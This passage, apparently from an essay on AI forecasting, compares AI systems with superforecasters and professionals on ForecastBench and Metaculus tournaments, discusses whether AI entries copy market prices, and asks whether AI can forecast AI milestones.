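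Dropping weaker members probably helps a panel of chosen experts less than it helps a group of bots, because bots vary more in quality. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which giving more weight to human forecasters with good records substantially improved accuracy, but nobody has shown this for AI milestones. Weighting by records from 2022 would favour people who expected fast progress on benchmarks, while using records from 2025 would give them about the same weight as everyone else.

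Another method keeps all the forecasters and corrects the biases they share. Statisticians fit a formula to past forecasts that makes the stated odds more accurate, then apply it to new forecasts. Metaculus (2026) found that this improved its bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by a small amount, 0.016. The gain could be larger for AI milestones if forecasters consistently underestimated progress. Multiplying the odds by four, for example, turns a 5% forecast into 17%. But forecasters on Metaculus's 2019 questions underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power, so a single correction would have made one of these errors worse.

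### AI systems against superforecasters

If AI systems could forecast as well as the best people, anyone could ask the same forecaster as many questions as they liked, which would help people with weak evidence catch up. The main test of AI forecasting is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of its questions come from regularly updated data, such as stock prices, and half from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

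Forecasters also disagreed about when AI would pass this test. Good Judgment reports that in LEAP's fifth wave, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' benchmark score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Metaculus notes that a straight-line projection of scores gave November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

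Extrapolating the trend gave the closest forecast. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, has several models search for information and combines their forecasts. Its difference from the superforecasters could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). On the questions from forecasting sites, it ranked above the median superforecaster. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

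Good Judgment objected to the comparison because the superforecasters' score dates from July 2024, when they answered largely alone and hardly revised their forecasts. They normally work in teams and update. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty to compare the scores. Good Judgment also thinks many of the questions are unlike those its clients ask. One example, whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, depends more on sports data than on judgement.

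Some of the superforecasters on the LEAP panel also warned that the institute tests many AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass the human score by luck. Something like this had already happened on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which uses only the data questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) says that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March, but only one did in April, after more questions had resolved. By July, 17 systems ranked above them, which is harder to explain by luck.

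The most serious objection is that the AI systems might be copying prices from forecasting sites. Each question from one of these sites comes with the site's recent price, and in an earlier test, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis of the public data, Dominus (2026) calculated that submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9 on ForecastBench's index, where higher is better. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6.

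Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen, and none did demonstrably better once he allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Good Judgment's objection therefore applies to many of the AI entries, but it doesn't explain why the best one matched the superforecasters.

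The human score is old, and that remains a fair complaint. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should produce a newer one to replace it.

### Results from fresh human forecasts

Metaculus's tournaments avoid that problem because ten professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. A score of zero means the bot team and the professionals did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

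| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

For four seasons, the bots showed no sign of catching up. In its May 2026 review, Metaculus said the professionals had won every comparison by a large margin, and its trend line suggested that simple bots would overtake them around June 2027. Good Judgment quoted the large margin in July. But the most recent result either could cite was from mid-2025. Metaculus did not publish the spring 2026 analysis until September, so the gap still looked wide all summer even though it had almost closed by spring.

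Individual professionals are still slightly ahead of the bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. As teams, the professionals and bots performed too similarly to tell which was better, and the summer difference has a p-value of 0.935.

Open competitions provide similar evidence. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind partly because the models had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters.

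### Can AI forecast AI?

Forecasters' accuracy on elections and interest rates doesn't carry over to AI milestones. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but that both have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they agreed that there was only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and both scored badly when OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result followed in September.

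One reason may be that AI forecasters have learned the same habits as people. Metaculus tells all of its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". The institute found a similar assumption among its sceptics in 2023. The advice is sound on most subjects, but it pushes forecasts of AI results in the wrong direction. However, none of Metaculus's own bots reached the top ten in the spring of 2026, and the makers of the best systems may give them different instructions.

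AI forecasters could be more useful for conditional questions like the ones METR asked. Ten yes-or-no events can combine in 1,024 ways, far too many to put to a panel of experts, but an AI system could easily estimate them all. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind the best superforecasters.

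People also consult AI when forecasting. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from a version of GPT-4 made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. On questions that AI systems forecast well, this help should make people's forecasts more accurate and more alike. On AI milestones, it could move them toward the same low number. If the AI system took that number from a market price, which people had set, its agreement with them adds no new evidence.
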